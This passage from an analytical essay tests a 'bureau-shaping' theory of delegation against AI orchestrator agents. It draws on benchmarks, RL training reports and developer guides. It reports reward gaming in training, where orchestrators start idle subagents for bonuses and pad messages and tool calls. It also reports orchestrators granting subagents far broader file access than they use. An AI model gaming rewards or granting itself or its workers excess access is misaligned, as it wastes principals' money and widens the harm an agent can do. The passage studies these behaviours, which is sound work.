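The result most relevant to bureau-shaping comes from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Ding and colleagues ran on the same tasks in several versions of the harness. In the general version, the main agent could call on a planner, a read-only explorer, and a coder that could also write. In the specialized version, which all eight models in the table above used, the explorer became four specialists in academic papers, company data, financial markets and the web. The coder became two, one for office documents and one for outside services such as email and calendars.

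DeepSeek over-delegated on 7 of the 77 tasks (9.0 per cent) when it had general subagents, and the same model over-delegated on 44 (57.1 per cent) when it had specialized ones. Its under-delegation rate fell from 52.8 to 16.8 per cent, so it also delegated more where the researchers wanted it to.

Giving DeepSeek's subagents new job titles raised its over-delegation rate sixfold, which suggests that over-delegating is not a fixed habit of the model. In the general version, DeepSeek matched MiniMax-M3, which delegated least of the models in the table, and in the specialized version it ranked in the middle. Anyone who had tested it in only one harness would have misjudged its general tendency to delegate.

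Besides the different job titles, however, the specialized prompt contained an instruction that the general prompt lacked. The main agent was to delegate each subtask to the narrowest matching specialist, and to do the work itself when none matched. Some of the extra delegation may therefore be the agent following this instruction, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the specialists.

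A third version suggests that over-delegation could rise without the specialists. It kept the general subagents but required the main agent to call the planner first and then follow its plan. Over-delegation rose to 61.0 per cent. In a fourth version, the researchers put their own plan into the request, and DeepSeek followed it almost perfectly, delegating unnecessarily on 1 task and failing to delegate when it should have on 2. The model therefore delegated or did the work itself as instructed, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference of its own.

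The DeepSeek result is strong evidence against a fixed *rate* of over-delegation, but weaker evidence against a fixed preference for avoiding the work. In the notation of the previous section, an orchestrator delegates when v > d − c, where v is what it gains by avoiding the work, d is the cost of delegating and c is the cost of doing the job directly. Suppose v stays at 50 cents and a job costs $2 to do directly. If a specialist looks more reliable than a general helper, the model's estimate of d may fall from $3 to $2.40, and it will start to delegate even though v hasn't changed. An efficient orchestrator with v = 0 would also delegate more if its estimate of d fell far enough. To measure v, a tester would have to control what the model believes about prices, but the published prompts tell the model to be efficient without giving it any prices.

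The researchers compared these versions on DeepSeek alone, so the other seven models may be more set in their ways.

### How much the rates can bear

The annotations favour parallel work. When writing their plans, Ding and colleagues tried to create as many chances as possible for subagents to work at the same time, and to keep exploratory reading out of the main agent's context window. These aims are reasonable if the principal is in a hurry, but they don't account for cost.

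When DeepSeek followed the researchers' own plans, it succeeded on the tasks it delegated about as often as it did alone and used about 13 per cent fewer steps, but at more than three times the cost. A principal who cared more about cost than speed would consider most of that delegation excessive, although it is nearly perfect by the benchmark's standard. The overall ranking also favours models that match the plans. Each model's overall score is its plan-matching score multiplied by the average of its scores for success, speed and cost, each set so that 50 per cent means no better or worse than working alone. GLM-5.3 came first although its average was 48.0 per cent. Kimi K3 averaged 52.6 per cent and was the only model to beat working alone on all three, but it came fourth because it made only about a quarter of the delegations that the plans called for.

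The prompts also encourage delegation. They contain rules about when to delegate, descriptions of the available subagents, and worked examples. The rules are fairly restrained. They allow delegation only if the subtask takes more than one step of reasoning or more than one tool call in sequence, and yields something that can be checked independently. Yet every example in the published prompts ends with the main agent launching a subagent, even one where the whole job is a calendar entry and a notification email. The PhD student even states in the request that it is a multi-agent task and that a subagent must write each file, so a model that did that job alone would be disobeying the user.

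Giving each task a single label for all eight models is also a problem because whether a team beats a single agent depends on the model. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published multi-agent designs with a single agent, using OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 in every role. Researchers had fixed the designs beforehand, so the study measured the benefit of delegating, not whether a model chooses to delegate. The tests covered ten sets of problems in mathematics, reading, coding and following instructions, with three runs of 3,302 problems each. The single agent got 76.65 per cent right. One design, which evolves its agents' prompts, got 79.70 per cent right with 1.27 times the tokens. The other five scored between 1.71 and 8.76 points below the single agent.

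The results behind these averages vary widely by task. ChatEval, a design in which agents discuss their answers, beat the single agent by 22 points at following detailed instructions. On competition mathematics it got 4 per cent right, against 49 for the single agent. It used 4.34 times as many tokens overall. Fu and colleagues could trace the discussion's effect on the first answer in 371 arithmetic cases. The discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones.

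Jarvis is the design closest to an orchestrator, since a controller plans the task and hands the parts to executors. On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that need web searches and files, Jarvis with GPT-4.1 got 46.67 per cent right, against 37.58 for the single agent, and used fewer tokens. With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, Jarvis did worse than the single agent, at 26.06 per cent against 30.91. These were single runs, and the "single" agent could pass web research to a search helper. Even so, the same division of labour helped one model and not the other. Some of the 77 MS-Eval tasks said to need no subagents may well need them for a weaker model, and some said to need them may well not for a stronger one.

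Fu and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Code, a harness that creates agents as it works, running GPT-4.1. It answered 110 of the 165 questions and used about 53,000 tokens per question, while Jarvis answered 77 and used 332,000 per question. The harness, the batching and the step limits all differed, so the comparison can't show that the freedom to build a team caused the improvement. It does suggest that a team need not use a large number of tokens.

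These figures don't show why a model delegated. GPT-5.6 Sol's 72 unneeded delegations could come from the examples in its prompt, its training or imitation of human managers as easily as from a preference, and the benchmark has no condition that separates these explanations. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a small reason to doubt that OpenAI's models are naturally inclined to delegate. It counted how often twelve models called on their subagents. Apart from one weak model that could barely handle the tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did so least, at 374 and 383 times, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 683 times on the same scenarios. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are earlier versions than GPT-5.6 Sol and were tested in a very different harness.

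### What the main agent kept

Bureau-shaping also predicts that the orchestrator keeps control of planning, allocation, review and permissions. In MS-Eval, the researchers settled most of this in advance. Only the main agent could start subagents or declare the task finished. No subagent had the tool for declaring the task finished, and the specialized prompt instructed the main agent never to delegate that final signal. The researchers also fixed which tools each type of subagent had. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated nearly everything but kept the power to start subagents and declare the task finished, which it had no way to delegate.

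The researchers' own plans divide the work in much the same way. In the plan for the PhD student's request, subagents do the reading and write the files, while the main agent chooses the five papers, works out the statistics, and checks that the spreadsheet and the slides agree. This is quite close to the division of work that Dunleavy attributes to senior officials, but here people designed it to save time. An orchestrator that copied it would score well and also look like a bureau-shaper.

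Planning was the only function the main agent could either keep or delegate, since every version with subagents included a planner. But the two delegation rates exclude calls to the planner, so a model that delegated the planning and did all the routine work itself, the opposite of bureau-shaping, would count as not having delegated at all.

ClawArena-Team gives the main agent much more of the manager's job, including building its own team. For each subagent, the main agent writes the instructions, picks one of three types of worker (for text, for images and video, or for sound), and decides which tools and folders the subagent may use. But it has to delegate, because it can read only text and open only some of the files, so it needs subagents for the images, recordings and closed folders. The test has 41 scenarios in fields such as law, medicine and engineering, with 258 rounds of questions,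 and the files sometimes change between rounds. All main agents have the same pool of workers, so differences in score come from how they manage those workers.

The scoring multiplies the share of rounds completed correctly by the average of four management measures. They cover whether subagents used the tools they received, whether read-only subagents received tools that could change things, whether subagents used the files they received, and whether images and sound went to models that could process them. The measure for files is

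workspace precision = files the subagent opened / files it was allowed to open

A subagent that is allowed to open ten files and opens four scores 40 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest average, at 49.2 per cent, and most of the other models fell between 37 and 48. Tool grants were tighter, at roughly 70 to 80 per cent for most models. By contrast, the capable models nearly always sent pictures to a model that could process images and rarely gave a read-only worker the ability to change files.

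These managers routinely gave subagents access to at least twice as many files as they used. Xiong and colleagues found no sign that the extra access produced more correct answers, and they point out that broad access increases the damage a misbehaving subagent can do.

This doesn't fit a manager that guards its control. The main agent still made every decision about access, because the harness gave it that job, but it made those decisions carelessly. It may have granted broad access to save trouble, since a subagent that already has the whole folder won't fail because it lacks one file. That motive might resemble that of Dunleavy's officials, who also like to keep routine supervision to a minimum, but a model that can't predict which files a worker will need would grant the same access. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by giving the main agent a list of the files each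 job requires and seeing whether it still grants access to the rest.

The models also differed in ways not reflected in their scores. Ten of the twelve scored within ten points of each other, from 43.9 to 53.8 per cent. Among the capable models, the average number of times a subagent tried to open something off limits ranged from 0.48 under GPT-5.5 to 5.78 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the two managers' grants were about equally precise. Price was a poor guide to management quality. For the main agent alone, a full run cost about $93 with Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.0 per cent, and $1.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 46.4. The results come from a single run with one set of fairly modest subagents, and Xiong and colleagues accept that stronger subagents might let a sloppy manager succeed.

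*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) went further and barred the main agent from doing any of the work. The agent may not use the task's tools or answer a question itself, and it doesn't see all of the material. These restrictions were meant to stop the main agent's own knowledge from influencing the results, but they also make every model behave like a pure coordinator. The benchmark has eight types of task, with 50 examples each, ranging from hard mathematics to a treasure hunt on an unknown map.

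The benchmark can show how well models do the work that a bureau-shaper would want to keep. A language model graded each main agent on dividing the task, assigning the parts and combining the results. Combining got the lowest marks overall, and the weaker models did especially badly at it. If an orchestrator were free to delegate that step but insisted on doing it itself, it would be keeping the part of the job that these models do worst. Efficiency would then be a less convincing explanation for the choice, but still a possible one, because nobody tested whether a subagent would have combined the results better.

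More delegation didn't reliably save time either. Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of Kimi K3, kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, is the only one that has results both as a coordinator and working alone. It averaged 33.05 as a coordinator and 23.76 alone, but as a coordinator it could delegate to other models, including some that scored higher than it did alone. It did worse as a coordinator than alone on two of the eight tasks, finding the cause of software failures and downloading sets of files.

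Gao and colleagues then turned what had worked in earlier runs into notes and put them in the main agent's context window. The notes covered workflow, practical tips and profiles of the available workers. With them, GPT-5.4 improved on all four tasks, and its score for finding the cause of software failures rose from 10.00 to 16.42. The same notes helped other models in 14 of 16 comparisons. Removing the worker profiles hurt performance most. Like the DeepSeek result, this shows that what an orchestrator has read about its subagents can change how it manages them, even when the model stays the same.

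A tester could adapt MS-Eval to run the two tests from the previous section, one where delegating the legwork loses money and one where delegating the planning saves it. Its harness already has a planner and several kinds of worker, and the researchers know what each task costs a single agent. The tester would have to tell the main agent the price of each option and remove the delegation examples from the prompt.

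## What training orchestrators shows

Training can help show where a tendency to delegate comes from, because developers choose what to reward and can watch whether delegation rises or falls as a result. Benchmarks show little about this because they compare finished models.

Several teams have trained orchestrators by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model can therefore learn to divide the work without being shown the right way to do it.

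### What the reward counts

An orchestrator can typically take three kinds of action, according to Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*. It can act directly, for example by running a search, it can delegate a subtask, or it can finish and give its answer. They write the goal of training as

maximize E[ success − λ × cost ]

where success is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, E is the expected value, and cost may include tokens, tool calls, time or money. The weight λ sets how much cost matters.

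Suppose an orchestrator can do a job directly for $2, with an 80 per cent chance of success, or delegate it for $3, with an 82 per cent chance. If the cost penalty λ is zero, delegating scores 0.82 and working directly scores 0.80, so training favours delegating. If λ is 0.05 per dollar, delegating scores 0.82 − 0.15 = 0.67 and working directly scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so training favours working directly.

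If a correct answer is worth $20 to the principal, the right λ is 0.05, because a dollar is worth a twentieth of a success. The two extra percentage points are then worth 40 cents but cost a dollar, so an orchestrator trained with λ at zero would waste 60 cents on every such job. To an outside observer, the orchestrator would seem to gain something from avoiding the work, but the real cause would be that its training ignored cost.

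AOrchestra's orchestrator has no tools for acting directly, so it can only delegate or finish. Ruan and colleagues improved it without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,000 examples of the larger Gemini 3 Flash orchestrating. The small model then made 56 per cent more attempts at its tasks and got 68.48 per cent of the GAIA research questions right, up from 56.97. The average cost rose from $0.36 to $0.68 a question, or about $2.78 for each additional correct answer. The small model delegated more because it had copied a model that delegated more, and many principals would think the result worth the money.

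In a separate experiment, another model read records of the orchestrator's runs, including their costs, and rewrote the orchestrator's prompt over five rounds. The average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57, and accuracy rose by three percentage points, or five questions out of 165. The orchestrator also chose which model each subagent ran on, so some of the saving may have come from using cheaper subagents rather than fewer.

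### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the fullest public account of an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. The team used copies of the model from an earlier stage of its training as subagents. These copies were frozen, so only the orchestrator learned. It received the subagents' results in the same way as the results of a web search.

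Moonshot froze the subagents because the final answer poorly indicates which agents did well. A team can get the right answer even though one subagent made mistakes, or the wrong answer even though most did good work, so training every agent on the same final score would reward some bad work and penalize some good work. With the subagents fixed, any improvement has to come from better coordination.

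Moonshot's team then wrote tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some required searching many independent sources, and others involved long documents or bulk downloads. The requests included no instruction to work in parallel, but the team designed the tasks so that doing so would help.

The reward for each attempt had three terms:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

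The first term, r_parallel, is a bonus for starting subagents. Moonshot added it to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself although it could delegate. But this bonus also encourages "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The middle term, r_finish, therefore rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term, r_perf, scores the result.

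If a correct answer earned 1 point and each new subagent earned 0.05, an orchestrator that started 40 idle subagents and got the answer wrong would earn 2 points, while one that started five useful subagents and got it right would earn 1.25. The r_finish term makes idle subagents less attractive, though an orchestrator could presumably still collect it by assigning trivial subtasks. As another safeguard, Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the result counted.

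*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a paper on a similar training problem, suggests why an orchestrator might stop delegating without a bonus. The orchestrator gets feedback from a subagent only when the subagent has finished, often after dozens of steps, and the final reward comes after several subagents have run. A model that acts directly sees the result of each step at once. Early in training, the orchestrator also writes poor briefs, so delegating may work less well than doing the job itself. Training would then make delegation rarer before the orchestrator has had much practice at it.

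### Critical steps

Moonshot also changed how it counted the length of a run. It used "critical steps", the measure that Ding and colleagues later used in MS-Eval. For a run divided into stages,

critical steps = Σ ( S_main + max S_sub )

where the sum runs over the stages, S_main is the number of steps the main agent takes in a stage, and max S_sub is the number taken by the slowest subagent in that stage.

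Suppose the five refuse contracts take 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20 steps to research, and writing the answer takes one more. A single agent needs 51 steps. An orchestrator that gives each town to a subagent needs 22, because it uses one step to start them, waits 20 steps for the slowest, and uses one step to write the answer.

| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 51 | 51 |
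| Five subagents, one per town | 22 | 52 |
| Six subagents, with the 20-step town split into two halves | 12 | 52 |
| Five subagents, plus five useless ones taking 5 steps each | 22 | 77 |

With a limit of 30 critical steps, the teams would finish but the single agent would run out. The measure also rewards dividing the work sensibly, since splitting the slowest part saves ten steps, while other splits save none.

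The last row shows a weakness in counting only critical steps. The five useless subagents add none because they finish before the slowest useful one. By this measure they neither help nor hurt the orchestrator, but the principal pays for 25 extra steps. None of the three reward terms counts tokens. Moonshot AI warns in its help page, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, that a swarm task uses several times the credits of an ordinary agent task.

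Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Kimi K2.5 got 60.6 per cent right as a single agent and 78.4 per cent with subagents. Most of that gain may come from managing memory, because a single agent that discarded old material when its context window filled up got 74.9 per cent.

When Moonshot AI ran the BrowseComp test, it limited the main agent to 15 steps and each subagent to 100, according to its announcement, *Kimi K2.5*. A main agent with 15 steps can't do much research itself. The resulting division of labour looks like the one Dunleavy describes, but Moonshot imposed it through the step limits.

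### Two failures in opposite directions

Serial collapse is evidence against the idea that models start with a strong preference for managing. A bureau-shaper would delegate routine work without extra reward, even if that left the principal somewhat worse off. Moonshot's orchestrator delegated reliably only after it received extra reward for delegating.

This evidence is limited to one company's account of one model family. Moonshot calls serial collapse a common failure but gives no rate for it. Training could also have removed a mild preference for delegating before anyone could measure it, if early attempts at delegating went badly.

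Moonshot's help page defines serial collapse differently, as handing everything to a single subagent to avoid coordinating. An orchestrator that did this would give up the management as well as the routine work, so it wouldn't be bureau-shaping either.

Spurious parallelism looks more like bureaucratic behaviour, because the orchestrator starts subagents it doesn't need, but it is closer to what Niskanen's budget-maximizing official does than to what Dunleavy's bureau-shaping official does. The orchestrator starts more subagents because each one earns points, and it would start fewer if each one lost points. Neither failure requires a preference for managerial work.

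### Training on the outcome alone

In a later experiment, reported in *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) left out the bonus. They trained a main agent and its subagents together, using a method they call LEAD-RL. The main agent could search on its own or start up to 16 subagents in a run. A run scored 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, with no reward for delegating, working in parallel or saving steps.

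The training compares four runs of the same question. Each run's advantage, the amount by which training strengthens or weakens its choices, is

A = (R − mean R) / standard deviation of R

where R is the run's reward. If one run of the four is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct run gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58.

The main agent receives this figure unchanged. For the subagents, a separate model first judges whether each one's report was helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report in a failed run gets 0 in place of −0.58, and a harmful report in the successful run gets 0 in place of 1.73. This is a different answer to the problem of credit that led Moonshot to freeze its subagents. (Wu and colleagues also scale the subagents' figures so that starting more of them doesn't produce a larger total adjustment.)

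They compared LEAD-RL with two other methods that used the same outcome reward. All three started from a model already trained on examples. "Speedup" is total steps divided by critical steps, so it is 1 when nothing runs in parallel.

| Training on BrowseComp questions | Accuracy (%) | Critical steps per question | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50 | 403 | 1.35 |
| Main agent trained, subagents frozen | 70.39 | 422 | 1.42 |
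| Both trained, same credit for all | 71.00 | 323 | 1.39 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.49 | 244 | 1.71 |

Wu and colleagues don't report how many times the main agent delegated, so we don't know whether it did so more often or less often after training. More of the work ran in parallel, since speedup rose from 1.35 to 1.71. The main agent may have started more subagents at once, or started the same number and divided the work more evenly. The total amount of work seems to have fallen. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly 545 steps per question before training and 418 after.

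The comparison also depends on the starting point. Before it learned from any examples, the original model, Ling-3-Flash, had a speedup of 1.69 and needed 251 critical steps, so parallel work hardly changed over the whole course of training. Delegation became much more useful, however. Access to subagents lowered the original model's accuracy from 59.0 to 58.0 per cent but raised the trained model's from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent.

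The version with frozen subagents is the closest match to Moonshot's method, and it did not collapse into working alone even without a bonus. Moonshot's result therefore supports only a narrower claim, that a bonus may be needed to get delegation started. The starting model here already ran some of its work in parallel, and rewarding outcomes alone was enough to keep it doing so. The version with frozen subagents was also less accurate than the starting model.

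Without a cost term, the runs tended to get longer. At the thirtieth update, the smoothed average on the training questions was 296 critical steps with frozen subagents, at about 50 per cent accuracy, and 132 with LEAD-RL, at about 55 per cent. After about 50 updates, LEAD-RL's runs began to lengthen faster too, with no lasting gain in correct answers. We would expect this if λ is zero, because an extra search that might help doesn't reduce the orchestrator's reward.

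Wu and colleagues describe one successful run in detail. The task was to find the number of extras in a 1980s cricket match that had an unusual dismissal, three ducks and three run-outs. The main agent picked five candidate matches and sent a subagent to check each. Four didn't meet the conditions. The main agent then looked up the remaining match's scorecard itself, checked it again, and added 20 and 14 to get the total. It kept the planning and the review, as a bureau-shaper would, but it also repeated some of the work it had delegated. One chosen example can't establish how often this happens.

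### Padding and idle subagents elsewhere

Other training projects report similar problems. Zhang (2026), an independent researcher, surveys 84 papers, systems and benchmarks in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and finds that agents pad their work with whatever earns reward. When developers reward parallel work, orchestrators start subagents that do nothing useful. When a judge scores the agents' messages, the messages get longer, and when successful tool calls earn points, agents make redundant ones.

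Subagents can also contribute little and still share the credit, which Zhang calls free-riding. If every agent receives the team's score, training rewards a subagent for doing nothing in a successful run. SHARP, a method in the survey, tries to correct this by estimating how much each agent added to the result. In LEAD-RL, even after training, the judge rated 31.5 per cent of subagent reports helpful, 9.9 per cent harmful and almost 59 per cent neutral. Neutral reports include duplicated work and unsupported guesses, but also genuine searches that found nothing, some of which a principal may reasonably accept.

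Zhang describes the opposite problem from a large idle staff, in which orchestrators send nearly everything to one subagent because it is slightly better than the rest. The survey gives no indication of how common any of these failures are, and its selection of papers isn't exhaustive.

Most usefully for bureau-shaping, Zhang found no method that gives an orchestrator credit for declining to start a subagent. When an orchestrator starts one and the run succeeds, you can't tell from the record whether it would have succeeded without the subagent. Zhang also found no method that trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

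Comparing several runs of the same question partly solves this problem, provided that some runs delegate and others don't. But the reward has to include cost. Suppose all four runs are right, two of them working directly at $2 each and two delegating at $3 each. If the reward counts only outcomes, every run scores 1 and every advantage is zero, so training doesn't discourage the extra spending. With a penalty of λ = 0.05 per dollar, the direct runs score 0.90 and the delegated ones 0.85, and training shifts the orchestrator towards working directly.

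### Which rewards would produce bureau-shaping

The table lists how different rewards should affect each half of the bureau-shaping prediction. These are inferences from how the rewards work, and nobody has tested the rewards against one another.

| What the reward counts | Excess delegation of legwork | A reason to keep the planning |
|---|---|---|
| Success minus the whole team's cost | No, if λ is right | Only if keeping it is cheaper or better |
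| Success alone | Possible, because waste carries no penalty | Only if keeping it improves results |
| Success within a limit on critical steps | Yes, if the principal cares more about money than time | Only if keeping it helps |
| Success plus a lasting bonus for each subagent | Yes | None |
| Success minus the orchestrator's own cost | Yes | None, because planning costs it too |
| Success minus the orchestrator's own cost, plus credit for plans it writes | Yes | Yes |

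Some developers already include cost in the training reward. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator with frozen workers to maximize performance and minimize cost. In *History Matters* (2026), agents learn whether to do a task, delegate it or stay inactive, mainly to keep costs down. Such rewards should discourage excess delegation, as long as the cost includes everything the subagents spend.

A developer who counted only the orchestrator's own tokens would give it an incentive to hand off legwork whenever it could, as in the first half of Dunleavy's model. In the earlier example, the orchestrator would compare $2 of its own work with perhaps 20 cents spent writing a brief, and would ignore the rest of the $3 bill. It would also hand off planning unless something made planning worth keeping.

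*E³-Orch* rewards the orchestrator for plans that are complete and executable. Combining this reward with a cost penalty that left out the subagents' spending would reward the orchestrator for writing plans and penalize it for doing the legwork itself. *E³-Orch* penalizes the cost of execution, which should counteract that incentive, so the combination is a warning for designers rather than a description of that system.

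More often, the harness determines whether the orchestrator keeps control, which is the second half of the prediction. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, the orchestrator sets each subagent's goal, context, tools and budget because the system gives it that job. If a reward also encouraged too much delegation, such an orchestrator would match both halves of the prediction without any preference for planning.

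A habit of delegating could also outlast the reward that created it. Moonshot removed its bonus by the end of training, but an outcome reward does little to correct unnecessary delegation that doesn't change the answer. The available evidence suggests that no strong habit remained. Kimi K3, which now runs Moonshot's swarm, had the second-lowest over-delegation rate in MS-Eval. But K3 is a later model, and its training may have differed.

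## What deployed orchestrators and AI managers have done

Anthropic warns developers in its guide *Prompting best practices* that Claude Opus 4.6 has a "strong predilection for subagents" and may start them where a simpler approach would do.

In its example, Opus 4.6 may send a subagent to explore code when running grep would be faster and would find enough. Grep is a standard command that searches files for a piece of text, such as a function's name.

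In that case the user waits longer and pays for more tokens without getting a better answer, so the delegation is excessive. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, the main agent has to write a brief, and a new subagent usually loads its own instructions, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the project's state before it starts work. Suppose all this uses 15,000 tokens and a direct search uses 1,000. The grep example doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 recognized a difference like this and delegated anyway, or misjudged the size of the job.

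As a remedy, Anthropic suggests adding a short paragraph to the prompt. It tells the model to use subagents for work that can run in parallel, needs its own context window or doesn't depend on shared information, and to do simple tasks, single-file edits and sequences of connected steps itself. Developers' prompts may also have caused some of the problem. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to standing instructions than earlier models did, so a line in capital letters written to stop earlier models from underusing a tool may make these models overuse it.

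### Habits that change from one model to the next

Anthropic has also published guides to individual models. The table adds four, in order of the models' release: *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, *Prompting Claude Opus 5* and *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*.

| Model | Habit Anthropic reports | Anthropic's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Uses subagents heavily, sometimes needlessly | Explain when subagents are worth using and when they aren't |
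| Opus 4.8 | Starts fewer subagents by default | Explain when subagents are wanted |
| Fable 5 | Starts parallel subagents more readily than earlier models | Use subagents often, with guidance on when |
| Opus 5 | Delegates more readily than earlier models | Keep subagents for large, independent tasks, or cap their number |
| Fable 5.1 | Often waits while its subagents run | Let it do other work in the meantime |

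The tendency to delegate rose, fell and rose again. We wouldn't expect that if models simply came to prefer managing as they became more capable, though five models from one company are too few to settle the matter. Anthropic's list of changes between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 doesn't mention delegation.

A model that delegates more readily isn't necessarily delegating too much. Anthropic recommends using subagents often with Fable 5, which it considers much more dependable than Opus 4.8 at running several at once. It is more cautious with Opus 5 because delegation multiplies the cost and time of small tasks. In its sample instruction, Anthropic tells Opus 5 not to delegate anything it could finish in a few tool calls, and to use one subagent rather than several if one is enough.

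Anthropic earns money from tokens, so its warnings against wasteful delegation are more credible than its encouragement to delegate. But the guides don't report how often Opus 4.6 made the grep mistake or how much the suggested paragraph reduced it. OpenAI also advises developers who use GPT-5.5 for coding to be explicit about subagent delegation, but doesn't say whether the model tends to delegate too much or too little.

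Opus 4.6's delegation may be part of a wider habit of doing too much. Anthropic reports that the model explores more than earlier models before it starts work, and that it tends to create extra files and build in flexibility that nobody requested. An official trying to escape routine work would be unlikely to create more of it. Opus 4.8 tends to reason where it could use a tool. Starting a subagent is a tool call, so its restraint in delegating may just reflect this general tendency.

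Bureau-shaping also predicts that the orchestrator reviews the work itself, but Anthropic's advice suggests that Claude models sometimes delegate the review. The sample instruction for Opus 5 forbids the model to use subagents to double-check its own work, which would be an odd rule if the model always did its own checking. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead recommends review by a subagent with a fresh context window, because this tends to work better than self-criticism. The main agent keeps control in either case because it still decides what to do about the reviewer's findings.

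Fable 5.1's waiting also fits the bureau-shaping model poorly. Dunleavy's officials shed routine work to make time for policy. Anthropic found that lead agents finished coding tasks sooner on average, at similar quality and cost, when they could keep working while their subagents ran. Yet Fable 5.1 often waited for its subagents to finish even when it could have kept working, so it doesn't seem to delegate in order to free itself for more interesting work.

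### One user's logs

*Opus 4.5 → 4.6* (Christie, 2026) provides weak evidence about Opus 4.6, from 2,837 tasks in one person's Claude Code sessions between December 2025 and February 2026. Opus 4.5 used subagents on 155 of its 1,900 tasks (8.2 per cent), and Opus 4.6 on 188 of its 937 (20.1 per cent). The share of subagents that the model started on its own initiative rose from 55 to 84 per cent.

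Almost all the growth was in explorers, subagents that can read files but not change them. Opus 4.5 started about 9 per 100 tasks, and Opus 4.6 started about 27. General-purpose subagents, which can also write code, rose only from about 6 to 8. A model would delegate this way to save space in its context window. If it wanted to avoid legwork in general, we might expect it to hand over more of the coding too.

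The user didn't assign tasks to the two models at random. Moderate or harder tasks made up 41 per cent of Opus 4.6's work, against 34 per cent of Opus 4.5's, and the Opus 4.6 data covered only 13 days. Claude Code also changed between the two periods. Christie calls the findings anecdotal. The average cost per task was nearly the same, at $2.44 for Opus 4.5 and $2.56 for Opus 4.6, and the failure rate, as judged by a smaller Claude model, fell from 12.0 to 5.4 per cent. There is no sign that the extra subagents made this user worse off, but without a comparison of the same tasks with and without them, we can't tell whether they were excessive or worthwhile.

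### What Claude added to Willison's request

The closest deployed match to Dunleavy's division of labour comes from a short request that Willison (2026) made to Claude in July 2026. He was using Claude Fable in Claude Code and wanted his Fable allowance to last longer. The software developer Jesse Vincent had suggested telling Fable to hand smaller tasks to other models and to use its own judgement about which. So Willison told Claude to choose a suitable, less powerful model for all coding tasks and run it in a subagent.

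Claude saved this as a standing note in the project's memory folder. The note quotes Willison's sentence, and then adds several things he hadn't said:

- a reason, which is that writing code rarely needs the most capable model
- a rule for choosing the model, with Sonnet for substantial coding and the smaller Haiku for trivial edits
- a procedure, in which each subagent gets a self-contained brief and the main model reviews the result before committing it
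- a list of work that stays with the main model, covering design, auditing, data synthesis and anything else that depends heavily on judgement

A senior official in Dunleavy's model would be happy with that list, but part of it follows from Willison's request. He asked Claude to hand over only the coding, so design and data synthesis would have stayed with the main model anyway. Claude's clearest addition is the rule that the main model must review the code.

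Efficiency is enough to explain that rule, because a less powerful model will probably make more mistakes and Fable is better at catching them. The list would be stronger evidence of bureau-shaping if Willison had offered a cheaper model that reviewed code just as well and Claude had still kept the review for itself.

The note is also a plan, so it doesn't show that Claude reviewed every piece of code or kept all the design work. Willison reported that the arrangement seemed to be working well and that his Fable allowance was shrinking more slowly than before. He was the principal and was satisfied, so this doesn't look like excess delegation.

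The note could still have a lasting effect, because it turns one request into a general rule for the project. In Dunleavy's terms, it is an internal reorganization that Willison ordered and Claude worked out in detail. Willison could read and change the file, and he published it in full. A user who never opened the memory folder would know what instruction they gave, but not how Claude had divided the work in response.

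### Who sets the structure

Willison's arrangement was possible because Claude Code lets the main agent pick a model for each subagent. The harness sets many of the other terms of delegation. By default, no more than 20 subagents can run at once in a session. Subagents can start other subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation. At the lowest layer, the harness normally removes the tool for starting more, so a subagent there has to do the work itself.

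The total number of subagents has no limit. If each subagent took five minutes, a session that always had 20 running would complete 240 in an hour. The limit of 20 doesn't apply in a mode called ultracode, and the harness doesn't check the count when the main agent restarts a finished subagent. Users can change both limits or turn off the lower layers.

The harness also reserves some functions for the main agent. Most subagents can't ask the user a question, even if their definitions list the tool for doing so. Anthropic made that choice for every main agent, so the restriction isn't evidence that an orchestrator is guarding its access to the user, as an ambitious official might.

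Within these limits, the main agent decides whether to delegate and what to put in the brief. It decides whether to delegate partly from written descriptions of the available subagents, and Anthropic tells users that adding a phrase such as "use proactively" will encourage delegation. In the benchmark, DeepSeek likewise delegated far more when its subagents had specialist titles. However, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* warns that a long list of specialists makes Claude's automatic delegation less reliable.

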